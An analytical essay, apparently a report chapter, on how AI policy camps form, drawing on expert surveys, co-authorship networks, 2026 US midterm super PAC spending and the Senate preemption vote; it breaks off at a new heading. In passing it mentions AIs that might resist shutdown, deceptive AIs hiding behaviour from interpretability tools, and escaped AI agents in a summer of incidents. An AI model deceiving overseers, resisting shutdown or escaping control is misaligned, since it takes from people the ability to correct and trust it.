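Manifestos and essays show what prominent people think, but not how many others agree with them. Surveys can cover more people, and publication records show who works with whom without relying on self-reports. These data can be used to measure belief constraint, which is how well one opinion predicts another, and homophily, which is how much people form ties within their own group.

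### How well one opinion predicts another

The political scientist Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, described constraint as how well we can predict a person's other attitudes from one we know. For example, an American who opposed expanding Social Security was probably a conservative, and so probably also opposed federal aid to schools and steeply progressive taxes.

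Suppose ten people answer yes or no to three statements: fears of AI catastrophe are overstated, people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and developers should publish their models' weights. Each statement gets five yeses. With an even split like this, the correlation between two statements is the share of people who answer both alike minus the share who don't. If eight of the ten answer the first two alike, the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If six of the ten answer alike on each of the other two pairs, those correlations are 0.2. The average of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 is about 0.33, and that is the group's constraint. A value of 1 would let us predict every answer from any one of them, while 0 would mean that one answer tells us nothing about the others. (If two statements point in opposite directions, researchers reverse the scores of one first. Otherwise the negative correlations would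 cancel out the positive ones.)

A group can agree completely and still show no constraint. If ten PauseAI members gave identical answers to three questions, there would be no variation to correlate. Correlations show whether people in a mixed population disagree along a common line. Rapoport (1978) pointed out that they measure consistency across the whole electorate and reveal little about how one person's attitudes depend on each other.

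Converse also used "constraint" to mean that a person who changed one belief would have to change others. Coppock and Green (2022) tested this with survey experiments on ordinary people and political elites. Even among respondents whose opinions correlated, a change in one opinion didn't necessarily lead to a change in related ones. Another of their experiments suggested that elites seem so consistent because other people may be more likely to chide them when they aren't.

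That fits Converse's view of where constraint comes from. He thought logic contributed less than psychology, and psychology less than social life. In his account, a few people assemble ideas into packages, and everyone else learns which ideas go together, often without learning why. The packages can surprise outsiders. The Shakers, an American religious sect, withdrew from the world much as the Amish did, but they prized technology and invented an early washing machine. If people who fear AI also tend to oppose open weights, the correlation would be the same whether they reasoned their way from one view to the other or picked up both from the same forum.

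### Tools and agents

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and about a tenth responded. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also chose when they would like AGI to arrive: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible.

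The answers formed two clusters. In the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", people who thought future AIs would have no goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that we could always turn AIs off, and to want AGI sooner. In the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", people expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8.

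Field's clusters are weaker evidence of two camps than they appear, because the method made clusters easy to find. The diagram includes only the statements with the strongest correlations, and it links two statements if their correlation is at least 0.25. At that level, one answer accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other (0.25 squared). Field left out the statement that some AIs may deserve moral concern, which 57% agreed with but which had very little correlation with people's other views. A reader who sees only the diagram will therefore think that experts' beliefs are more closely related than they are.

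The clusters also group statements, not people. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks were generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. The spread of answers also suggests that many experts were near the middle of the scale. If they had formed two equal camps at opposite ends, the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) would have been 2. It was between 1.0 and 1.3 for all nine statements.

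Field's figures for safety researchers deserve particular caution. Most of these researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Their average scores are all exact sevenths, such as 1.57 (11/7) and 4.71 (33/7), which suggests that only seven people answered. They strongly rejected the idea that catastrophic risks are overstated and may be typical of safety researchers, but seven people from another programme could have answered quite differently.

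Respondents who knew the vocabulary of AI safety tended to be more worried. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI risk, and the survey can't separate the two explanations. The correlations are also small. For example, the belief that risks are overstated had a correlation of −0.23 with familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as self-preservation.

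Field also tried to change people's minds. Each respondent read one of four texts, three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article, and then rated the statements again. The ratings hardly changed, which Field takes as a sign of robust worldviews. But only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and an experiment of that size would detect only a large effect.

Even a much larger survey of this kind would cover only part of what makes a camp. Field's results cover beliefs about AI and how soon people want it, but not which laws respondents support or whom they work with. An academic who thinks AI is a harmless tool, for example, may never have met a technology lobbyist.

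### Disagreeing about the future or about what is good

Experts can make opposite demands because they have different goals, or because they share a goal but expect different events. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using nearly 500 episodes of AI researcher Lex Fridman's podcast, which features long interviews with scientists and executives. They used language models to break each guest's arguments about AI risk into premises and compare optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones, even if the guests had never met. They then used the models to classify each disagreement as one about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values.

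On existential risk, two-thirds of the underlying disagreements concerned forecasts or causes. Only 11% concerned values, though value judgements made up about 17% of the premises. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are manageable and Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

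Values mattered more in arguments about AI companions, where they accounted for about a third of the disagreements. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute evidence that chatbots reduce loneliness, but he doubted that comfort from a machine was the same kind of good as comfort from a person. Measuring loneliness could not settle that question. The sample for this topic was small, however, so the larger share of disagreements about values could be due to chance.

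If these results are right, disagreement about AI risk is weak evidence that people have different goals. LeCun might make Yampolskiy's demands if he came to share Yampolskiy's forecasts. Koçak and colleagues warn that disputes about forecasts can turn into conflicts of identity, which evidence does less to resolve.

One objection is that the models may have supplied conventional values that the guests didn't hold. People often don't state their values, and the models had to infer more than 40% of the value premises from the rest of the argument. The researchers reply that a separate project, in which experts who disagreed about AI risk argued with each other for months, also traced the dispute mainly to forecasts and beliefs about causes. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, though this tested only the extraction, not how the models classified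 disagreements.

These replies are reasonable for guests who think extinction would be terrible, but they help less with successionism. A guest who predicts that people will keep control of AI may never have to say whether losing control would be bad, so two optimists as far apart as Verdon and Andreessen could look identical. The comparison also pairs optimists with pessimists, so it can't detect a disagreement about values between two optimists.

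### Polling the AI safety community

Surveys of people close to AI safety have larger samples, but their respondents have come mostly through the movement's own websites. In 2024 AE Studio, a for-profit company that does alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue what people intend), surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 effective altruists. It recruited nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

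More than 60% of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field mostly works for the "race" side of Tegmark's two camps. The two groups differed in their moral values, with effective altruists scoring higher on compassion and alignment researchers higher on liberty. A researcher's liberty score was the most useful single predictor of their view on a pause. The answers are from 2024, before the advances and accidents of the past two years, and opinions may have changed considerably since.

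AE Studio also asked people to predict what others in their community thought, and both groups made large mistakes. Effective altruists ranked global health, animal welfare and research on priorities above AI risk and other existential risks, but they expected their fellows to rank the existential risks as most promising. About a quarter agreed that effective altruism should focus primarily on the long-term future, while respondents predicted that more than 40% would. Most alignment researchers didn't see progress in AI capabilities as incompatible with progress in alignment, though respondents expected their colleagues to.

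Insiders' impressions are therefore poor evidence of what a movement believes, which is another reason to doubt Teslo's estimate of support for handover. Part of the error about causes may have arisen because large funders gave AI risk a higher priority than most respondents did, and people mistook the funders' view for everyone's.

But the survey's design also pushed AI down the ranking. AE Studio aimed the second questionnaire at effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. People who think AI is the most important problem are more likely to do that work, so leaving them out would lower AI's score even if the movement as a whole ranked it first. Researchers can create a difference like this just by how they sort people into groups before counting.

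One reader suspected that the alignment sample was mostly junior people with time to spare. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents in that sample had funding for their work and that they came from organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The survey therefore reached people at those organisations, but it may not have represented them, because a single respondent was enough to put an employer on the list.

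A newer set of polls has the same weakness. In 2026 CaML, a group that wants AI systems to show compassion for all sentient beings, put 15 statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and collected 1,444 votes, or about 96 for each statement. It also polled 14 researchers privately on 14 of the statements. Among the forum voters, 84% thought deceptive AIs could hide unwanted behaviour from tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, while the researchers were almost evenly divided. The researchers leaned towards agreeing that preventing astronomical suffering deserved more effort, at the margin, than preventing existential catastrophe, while the forum voters leaned towards disagreeing.

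The panel's answer can easily be explained by its membership. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 members worked mainly on animal welfare or AI sentience, a much higher share than among alignment researchers. CaML agreed that its panel was unusually concerned with suffering. Forum voters were also self-selected, though CaML advertised the polls elsewhere to attract a wider range of people.

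The forum's most divisive statement was that the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. Votes ran from −5 to +5 and had a standard deviation of 3.1, about what we would get if they were spread evenly along the scale. A standard deviation that size could come from two camps or from a wide range of views. Some of the disagreement was also about what "neglects" means. People who agreed tended to compare the attention animals receive with how much animals suffer, while people who disagreed tended to compare it with the attention most humans give animals. Someone could consistently accept both comparisons.

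### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship networks record who works together. Even if researchers in two fields chose their co-authors at random, some would choose people from their own field. If one field contains a share p of the researchers and the other contains 1 − p, the expected share of co-authorship ties within a field is p² + (1 − p)². With 60 safety researchers and 40 ethicists, this is 0.36 + 0.16, or 52%. If 75% of the actual ties were within a field, the researchers would be favouring their own field.

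The share of ties expected to fall within a field by chance depends heavily on group sizes. With 90 safety researchers and 10 ethicists, random choice would keep 82% of ties (0.81 + 0.01) inside a field. Homophily of 83% would then be very close to chance, so the figure means little without the group sizes.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, the largest study of ties between the two fields, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside one field. It counted 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, leaving out anyone with only one paper. Safety authors were therefore about 55.1% of the total, and random pairing would put about 50.5% of collaborations inside one field (0.551² + 0.449²). Researchers thus seem to collaborate within their own field far more than chance would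 explain.

The result is less certain because the study classified another 2,328 authors, 51% of the network, as "mixed", meaning their papers contained terms from both fields. It also reports that 73.5% of ties involving a safety author stayed in safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author stayed in ethics. These percentages fit the overall figure if the calculation left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. For every 100 ties between the fields, there would be about 277 inside safety and 214 inside ethics, so 491 of 591 ties, or 83.1%, would be within a field. Safety authors would hold 55% of the ends of all ties, so 50.6% of ties would be within a field by chance. The observed share is still well above that, but the "over 80% of collaborations" figure describes a network in which half the authors had no clear field.

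The method is also partly circular, because the researchers labelled authors by the words in their papers and then counted shared papers as ties. Writing a safety paper together makes both people more likely to be labelled safety authors, so the method itself creates some homophily. Taken literally, the rule means that a pure safety author and a pure ethics author could never be recorded as collaborating, because their joint paper would make at least one of them a mixed author. The researchers checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but this can't correct for the problem because it also breaks the connection between a paper and its authors' labels. A better test would label people by their earlier papers and then see whom they wrote with next. The gap is probably real but smaller than the 83.1% figure suggests.

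The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lay on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety author and an ethics author. *Mind the Gap!* treats this as a sign that contact between the fields is fragile, but the share was still 52.9% when the authors' field labels were shuffled. Nearly all the concentration therefore comes from a few very prolific collaborators, who would connect almost any two groups in the network. Removing the 100 best-connected authors cut the top 1%'s share to zero with both real and shuffled labels, probably because it removed the top 1% themselves.

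Two other results are better evidence that these people matter. Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, so they had accounted for more than their share of ties across the divide. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with 21.5% in a randomly labelled network. This difference is statistically reliable but fairly small. On this measure, safety and ethics researchers look much less isolated from each other than the headline figure suggests.

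Conference papers also give only a partial picture of AI safety. The study left out preprints and forum posts for sensible reasons, such as avoiding double counting. But as Transformer describes, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside academia. A safety researcher and an ethicist who argued on a forum for years, or advised the same government office, would have no tie in the data.

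### Separate circles, overlapping problems

Researchers who rarely write together may still study the same risks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 AI safety papers, mostly from laboratories, institutes and individual researchers. They found seven kinds of risk that both fields study, including models that nobody can explain, unreliable benchmarks, malicious use and weak governance.

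The two fields often approach a shared problem for different reasons. Ethicists tend to want explanations that help people challenge a decision or hold someone responsible for a system's failure, while safety researchers tend to want explanations that let them prevent the failure. Their methods also differ. Ethicists often involve the people a system affects in its design, which safety researchers almost never do. Safety researchers monitor the written reasoning of AI models, a method ethicists had not taken up.

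The texts have also become more alike over time, mainly because safety papers moved towards the average ethics paper. This might reflect a real convergence. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also mention the possibility that researchers in both fields now write with the same AI tools, which make their prose more uniform.

The study also acknowledges that it assumes a two-way split between fields. It assigned papers to a field mostly by where they were published, and left out "sociotechnical AI safety", a newer area that tries to bring social science into safety research. Leaving that area out removed some of the most likely links between the fields, so the real overlap is probably larger than the study found. Also, a single person sorted all 3,550 papers into categories of risk, and another reader might have sorted them differently.

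The boundaries are even less clear when researchers describe themselves. In the survey for *Studying People to Study AI*, 77 of 93 respondents identified with more than one research area. However, the areas were technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, so someone could identify with two of them without working in both safety and ethics. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines least. Several interviewees thought the communities wanted much the same things, and attributed their separation to unfamiliar methods and not knowing whom to approach. But the survey recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics together, and people who think the other field is a waste of money are unlikely to attend it.

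A 2024 ethnographic study by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues helps explain how such separate circles form. It examines AI safety's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might join a reading group, discover the forums, take a job at an AI company on advice found there, and keep reading the forums after work. Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and existential risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

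On this account, safety researchers could write mostly with each other without being hostile to ethicists, because the members of each group met through different institutions. The study also supports counting AI safety as a social movement in Diani's sense. However, its choice of sites favours that conclusion, because studying a movement's forums, career programmes and competitions mostly reaches people who take part in them. It misses engineers who test models for dangerous behaviour but have never read LessWrong. Ahmed and her colleagues also chose not to examine AI ethics in depth, so their work can't show whether ethicists form an equally close community.

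The evidence suggests that there are two research communities with different training and few joint projects, but with enough problems in common to support a coalition on particular demands, such as independent testing or disclosure of training data. Co-authorship can't show whether such a coalition exists, because organisations can sign the same letter to a legislature without having written a paper together, and co-authors can vote for opposing candidates.

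### No comparable data on accelerationists

None of these studies was designed to sample accelerationists. The nearest group is the people in Field's survey who wanted more powerful AI "as fast as possible", but that answer doesn't show what they hoped to achieve or what they thought about regulation. The optimists in *Why They Disagree* are a worse substitute, because a person can think the risk of extinction is small without wanting to speed up AI development.

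A useful survey would ask e/acc supporters, technology investors and safety researchers whether it would be bad if AI replaced humanity, whether a federal law should override state AI laws, and whether developers should publish the weights of their best models. If accelerationists' answers to one question predicted their answers to the others, they would have more of a common outlook than their manifestos suggest. If they didn't, that would support treating "accelerationist" as a category rather than a political camp.

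Finding a fair sample would be difficult because there is no membership list and anyone can add "e/acc" to a profile. A questionnaire that Verdon posted to his followers would reach people who like Verdon, just as a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum reaches people who read that forum. Investors, who matter more for policy, might not reply.

Co-authorship wouldn't help much either, since few venture capitalists or pseudonymous posters publish at conferences. Their ties are more likely to be shared investments, board seats, jobs and private conversations. Some of these leave public records, but a researcher who relied on them would find the rich and well connected and miss most of the people who use the label.

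Researchers have more evidence about AI safety advocates than about accelerationists, which may make them look more organised by comparison than they are. Safety advocates discuss strategy on public forums, publish papers and answer surveys about themselves. A group of investors who agreed on a position in a private chat could be much more united and still leave researchers almost no data.

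## Checking who acts together in elections and legislation

The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide some of the best evidence of who acts together, and of whether they continue when they have to give something up. People can share a label for years without any such sacrifice. In the elections, donors had to spend money and let colleagues and reporters see where much of it went, and committees had to choose between candidates. Super PACs also have to report their spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

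### Counting the money by label and by faction

Transformer's tracker counts independent expenditures, meaning money that a committee spends for or against a candidate without going through a campaign. Gage uses its totals for 6 November to report that pro-safety committees had spent $44.4 million and pro-innovation committees $27.9 million. An earlier version of the tracker, with filings up to April, showed the pro-innovation side ahead by $8.15 million to $3.56 million.

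Other counts are close to Gage's. Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, put pro-AI spending at just over $29 million a few days before the vote. In mid-October, Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, reported $48 million from the safety side, including donations by individuals.

The figures don't match exactly, but the discrepancies are much smaller than the gap between the two sides. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the Leading the Future network had spent $28.4 million by mid-October, more than Gage gives for the whole pro-innovation side in November. Stan cites Citation Needed's tracker, which put all AI super PAC spending at $79 million, while Gage's total is $72.3 million. The counts probably differ in which committees and payments they include,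 and the reports that committees had to file by 3 December may change the totals.

But the pro-safety lead covers only disclosed spending on federal candidates. In September, Gage put Meta's political network, which concentrates on state elections, at more than $110 million. Build American AI, a nonprofit linked to Leading the Future, held about $50 million and does not have to name its donors. The industry may well have had more money than its critics and spent less of it on federal races.

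The two labels also combine very unequal factions. Tomorrow Together announced $4 million of spending, and news reports show at least $2.2 million from the Guardrails Alliance. That puts the AI populists at more than $6 million and leaves about $38 million for the AI safety committees, most of it from Public First's network. The populists had the best record of the three factions, although they had the least money.

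One Democratic primary, in New York's 12th district, accounts for about four-fifths of the spending gap between committees labeled pro-safety and those labeled pro-innovation. Pro-safety committees spent $21.3 million there, nearly half their total, and a pro-innovation committee spent $8.2 million. In all other races combined, pro-safety committees spent $23.1 million and pro-innovation committees spent $19.7 million.

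### What the four organisations wanted and won

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building up a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who favour strict regulation, and rewarding allies in both parties. Public First launched a few months later to counter Leading the Future and adopted the same structure, with one arm for Democrats and one for Republicans. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together spent the general election attacking candidates.

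| | Leading the Future | Public First | Guardrails Alliance | Tomorrow Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aim | One light federal law in place of state AI laws | Binding rules for leading developers, with support from both parties | Stronger AI rules; making industry money a liability | Making Democrats the party that stands up to the AI industry |
| Main backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman | Anthropic, its chief executive and some of its researchers | AI company employees; unions of teachers and professors | Democratic donors |
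| Candidates in November | Supported both parties, mostly in safe seats | Supported both parties | Opposed four Republicans and one Democrat | Opposed six Republicans |
| Results | Lost its three competitive races | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost | All five targets lost | All six targets lost |

Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit arm from spending the company's money on elections. The restriction may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a nonprofit's other costs lets the nonprofit spend other donors' money on campaigns. The nonprofit doesn't have to disclose those donors, so outsiders can't tell how much difference the restriction made.

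Voters often couldn't have known what the committees wanted. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that AI-linked super PACs with names such as Jobs and Democracy PAC supported at least seven congressional candidates in Texas with advertisements that did not mention AI. A win for one of these candidates therefore doesn't show that voters agreed with the PAC about AI.

Of the four, Leading the Future came under the most strain. Brockman cancelled a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff revolted. Hashim and Irwin also cite a report that Ron Conway, an investor and major Democratic donor, regretted giving to the network. The lead committee reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026.

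Brockman's withdrawal suggests a coalition more than a camp, since he seems to have been willing to pay for federal preemption until it caused trouble inside his own company. But the summer's incidents with escaped AI agents may also have changed his view of regulation, or he may have decided the money was being wasted. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

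Leading the Future was founded to discourage regulation, but its choice of candidates also drifted from that aim. It spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. It had little reason to support him except that he was likely to win and might remember its help.

### Whether committees with the same label opposed each other

Neither Gage's guide nor the race-by-race results in White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, mention a contest in which two pro-safety committees, or two pro-innovation committees, backed opposing candidates. Both sources concentrate on prominent races, so such a clash may have occurred in a smaller one. Committees on the same side could also easily avoid opposing each other, since they had hundreds of seats to choose from.

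The pro-safety committees worked for different House majorities. Public First's Republican arm supported Carlos De La Cruz and Alex Mealer in Texas, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida. If all four had won, Republicans would have been four seats closer to keeping the House, which Tomorrow Together was trying to take from them. The two organisations never had to attack each other's candidates, but a donor who gave to both would have funded work for and against a Republican majority.

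Guardrails Alliance had a similar dispute with Democrats. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reports that the group targeted Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported. Some Democrats warned that attacking their own members could help elect Republicans less inclined to regulate AI. That was unlikely in Gomez's district, where his opponent was a democratic socialist, but the complaint shows that Guardrails was willing to annoy its natural allies. Annoying allies is better evidence of commitment to its demand than attacking Republicans, which most of its supporters probably wanted to do anyway.

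### How far the Democratic wave explains the results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, the morning after the vote, that Republicans had lost at least seven Senate seats, and Gage later counted a Democratic gain of more than 40 House seats. Any committee that mostly attacked Republicans was therefore likely to look successful.

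Gage credits the AI populists with eleven wins out of eleven, but warns that the effects of their money and the wave are hard to separate. Both committees targeted Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so the eleven wins involve only ten candidates, nine of them Republicans.

A high success rate can come entirely from the choice of races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) shows this for Fairshake, whose spokesman advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The AI populists' choice of races also raised their success rate, because they targeted vulnerable Republicans in a year when many of them lost.

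Public First's results are a better comparison because the network supported candidates in both parties with the same set of demands. The Democrats it supported won in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California. The Republicans mostly lost, though Pete Ricketts won in Nebraska. If voters had rewarded support for AI safety, those Republicans should have done better. The comparison is rough, since the candidates ran in very different places and no Republican was going to win Scott Wiener's seat in San Francisco. Still, party seems to have mattered much more than Public First's support.

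Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were AI "boosters" on its own scorecard of votes and statements. That doesn't show that they lost because of their views on AI. If about 87% of Republicans in close races were boosters, about 13 of 15 losers would be boosters even if no voter cared about AI. A useful test would compare how often boosters and other Republicans lost in equally marginal districts.

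Some evidence suggests that AI mattered to voters independently of party. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, though people readily say an issue matters when a pollster asks about it. Gomez's defeat is also hard to explain by a swing against Republicans.

Campaign professionals clearly thought the subject would help them. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governors' races in which Democrats used advertisements about holding technology companies to account, compared with two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, argues that candidates test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them. This is a fair point about what the candidates believed, but the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption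 in Washington, which concern AI populists and have little to do with extinction. A Democrat who won with such an advertisement hasn't promised to support Public First's rules for frontier developers, let alone a pause.

### The primary in New York's 12th district

The 12th district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the June primary was likely to decide who would replace the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler. One candidate was Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a New York law that imposes safety and reporting duties on the largest AI developers. Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, spent $8.2 million against him. An early advertisement in this campaign argued that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (NPR, carried by WYSU, 2026).

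Four pro-safety committees spent a total of $21.3 million supporting Bores: Public First's Democratic arm spent $15 million, You Can Push Back $3.4 million, Dream NYC $2.5 million and Guardrails Alliance $395,000. Sledge gives the same total for the two main networks' spending both for and against Bores, but Gage's itemised amounts show that it covers only spending in his favour. Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 39% to 35%.

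The four committees had different backers. You Can Push Back belonged to Chris Larsen, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, while Dream NYC was backed by staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street. Guardrails was backed by unions and tech workers. These backers may not agree about much else, but they acted as a coalition in one race by all putting money behind the same candidate.

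Their agreement doesn't prove they had a joint plan. Once Leading the Future made Bores its main target, each committee had an obvious reason to defend him, and each could see from public filings what the others were spending. What Sabatier calls weak coordination would be enough to explain the result.

Leading the Future may have done as much as anyone to unite its opponents. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving because of Leading the Future's early spending. Other donors said they were motivated mainly by fear that industry money would silence candidates, rather than by a party or a particular policy. People who unite against such a threat may have little reason to keep working together once it is gone.

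Coordination didn't give the committees control of the result. By Gage's count, the pro-safety side outspent the industry side 2.6 to 1 and still lost. That ratio leaves out former mayor Michael Bloomberg, who put roughly $10 million into a super PAC for Lasher, his former aide. Adding his money to Think Big's narrows the gap to $21.3 million against $18.2 million. Bloomberg gave no AI-related reason for his spending, but he may have done as much to defeat Bores as Leading the Future did. One election also can't show what the pro-safety money achieved, since Bores might have lost by far more without it.

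Leading the Future defeated its target but did not get a friendlier congressman. Lasher, who won the primary, had also campaigned on AI safety, and he later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The defeat could still have worked as a warning to other legislators, if that was the group's aim. But the campaign was expensive, and the other side raised more money in response.

### Colleagues on opposite sides

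Bores's campaign also divided people at OpenAI. Brockman, the company's president, was one of the main donors to the network attacking Bores, and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, had helped found the network. But OpenAI employees were also among the donors to Dream NYC, which was on the other side of the primary.

An OpenAI employee was also Guardrails Alliance's largest donor as of September, at $200,000. Brookings describes Guardrails as the work of rank-and-file employees at the leading AI companies, who have much less money than their employers. They had other ways to apply pressure, as Brockman discovered. AI companies compete fiercely for researchers, so a threat to leave can matter more than a donation.

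One large donor doesn't show what most OpenAI employees think, and those who like the company's politics have less reason to organise. A better sign of wider support is an open letter from September 2026, signed by 1,300 researchers and employees of leading AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. The request is modest, since someone can want the means to slow down without wanting to use them yet, but it is far from what Leading the Future was formed to demand.

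*Battle over AI Creates New Political Allies and Enemies* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine International Viewpoint, sorts political and industry figures into two sides. It puts President Trump, David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, among those who want to accelerate AI, and Altman, Amodei and Musk on the other side with Bannon, Sanders and Warren. This fairly describes what they were saying that month, but it places Altman with two senators who want to reduce the power of companies like his, and opposite a network that his company's president had funded.

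Even if Altman sincerely wants a slower pace, OpenAI may still lobby against the rules that would require it. A map of political ties should therefore list the company's executives, political staff and researchers separately, with individual entries for some of them.

### The Senate vote against blocking state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's budget bill to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws. The House version would have blocked enforcement for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. The amendment came from two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, and two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Susan Collins.

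Opponents of the provision demanded only its removal, but for different reasons. Blackburn wanted to protect a law in her state, Tennessee, against using AI to imitate musicians' voices. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman, objected that the ban violated states' rights. Progressives such as Warren and Sanders distrusted the companies that would benefit, and more than 290 state lawmakers wanted to keep their own powers.

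The large majority makes the agreement look broader than it was. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the ban, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed and defeat was certain, so his vote doesn't make him an ally of Warren's on AI. To identify the coalition, we would need to look at who opposed the provision while it still had a chance of passing.

Their cooperation outlasted the vote. Supporters of preemption tried again later in 2025 through the annual defence bill, and Gage credits the same mix of progressives and right-wing populists with defeating them. In December, Trump instead signed an executive order that told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them (Sanders and Schneier, 2026, *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*).

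The order showed the limits of the alliance. Its members could defeat a clause in a bill by refusing to vote for it, but overturning the order would have required them to pass a law and probably override a veto. They would also have had to agree on what federal AI policy should be. A progressive might want strict liability for AI companies, while a libertarian might want no federal rules at all. AI safety advocates are divided on preemption too.

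Some of these politicians have other reasons to keep talking. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on AI surveillance. Progressives and libertarians had cooperated on surveillance long before the AI debate. Their alliance may last because the issue keeps coming back and each side knows what to expect from the other.

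### The Statement on Superintelligence

An even stranger group signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a conditional ban on superintelligence. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Steve Bannon, Prince Harry, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. More than 100,000 people eventually signed.

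People with different concerns could sign the text because it listed several dangers, including the loss of people's economic value and freedoms, threats to national security, and human extinction. A signatory needed to accept only one. Hinton and Bengio had warned for years that people might lose control of AI, while Bannon opposes the technology industry's power and its hopes of transforming human beings. Signatories could also disagree widely about how much public support should be enough to lift the ban.

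Most of the signatories risked almost nothing by signing. A retired official or a prince doesn't build AI and loses no income by asking others to stop. But the AI company employee left his name off because he feared for his career, and his absence is better evidence of what people risk by belonging to this group than most of the signatures are.

In October 2026, Hashim and Irwin reported, Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, took up the demand by calling for a ban on superintelligent AI and on AI that improves itself. He won, even though the pro-AI group Alliance for a Better Future had spent about $1 million supporting his opponent. But a politician can adopt a demand without joining the people who made it. The statement gave its signatories nothing further to do together, and Bannon and Rice went back to supporting opposite parties. By the tests used here,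 the signatories are a category, while the institute that recruited them is an organisation with a programme.

### Local opposition to data centres

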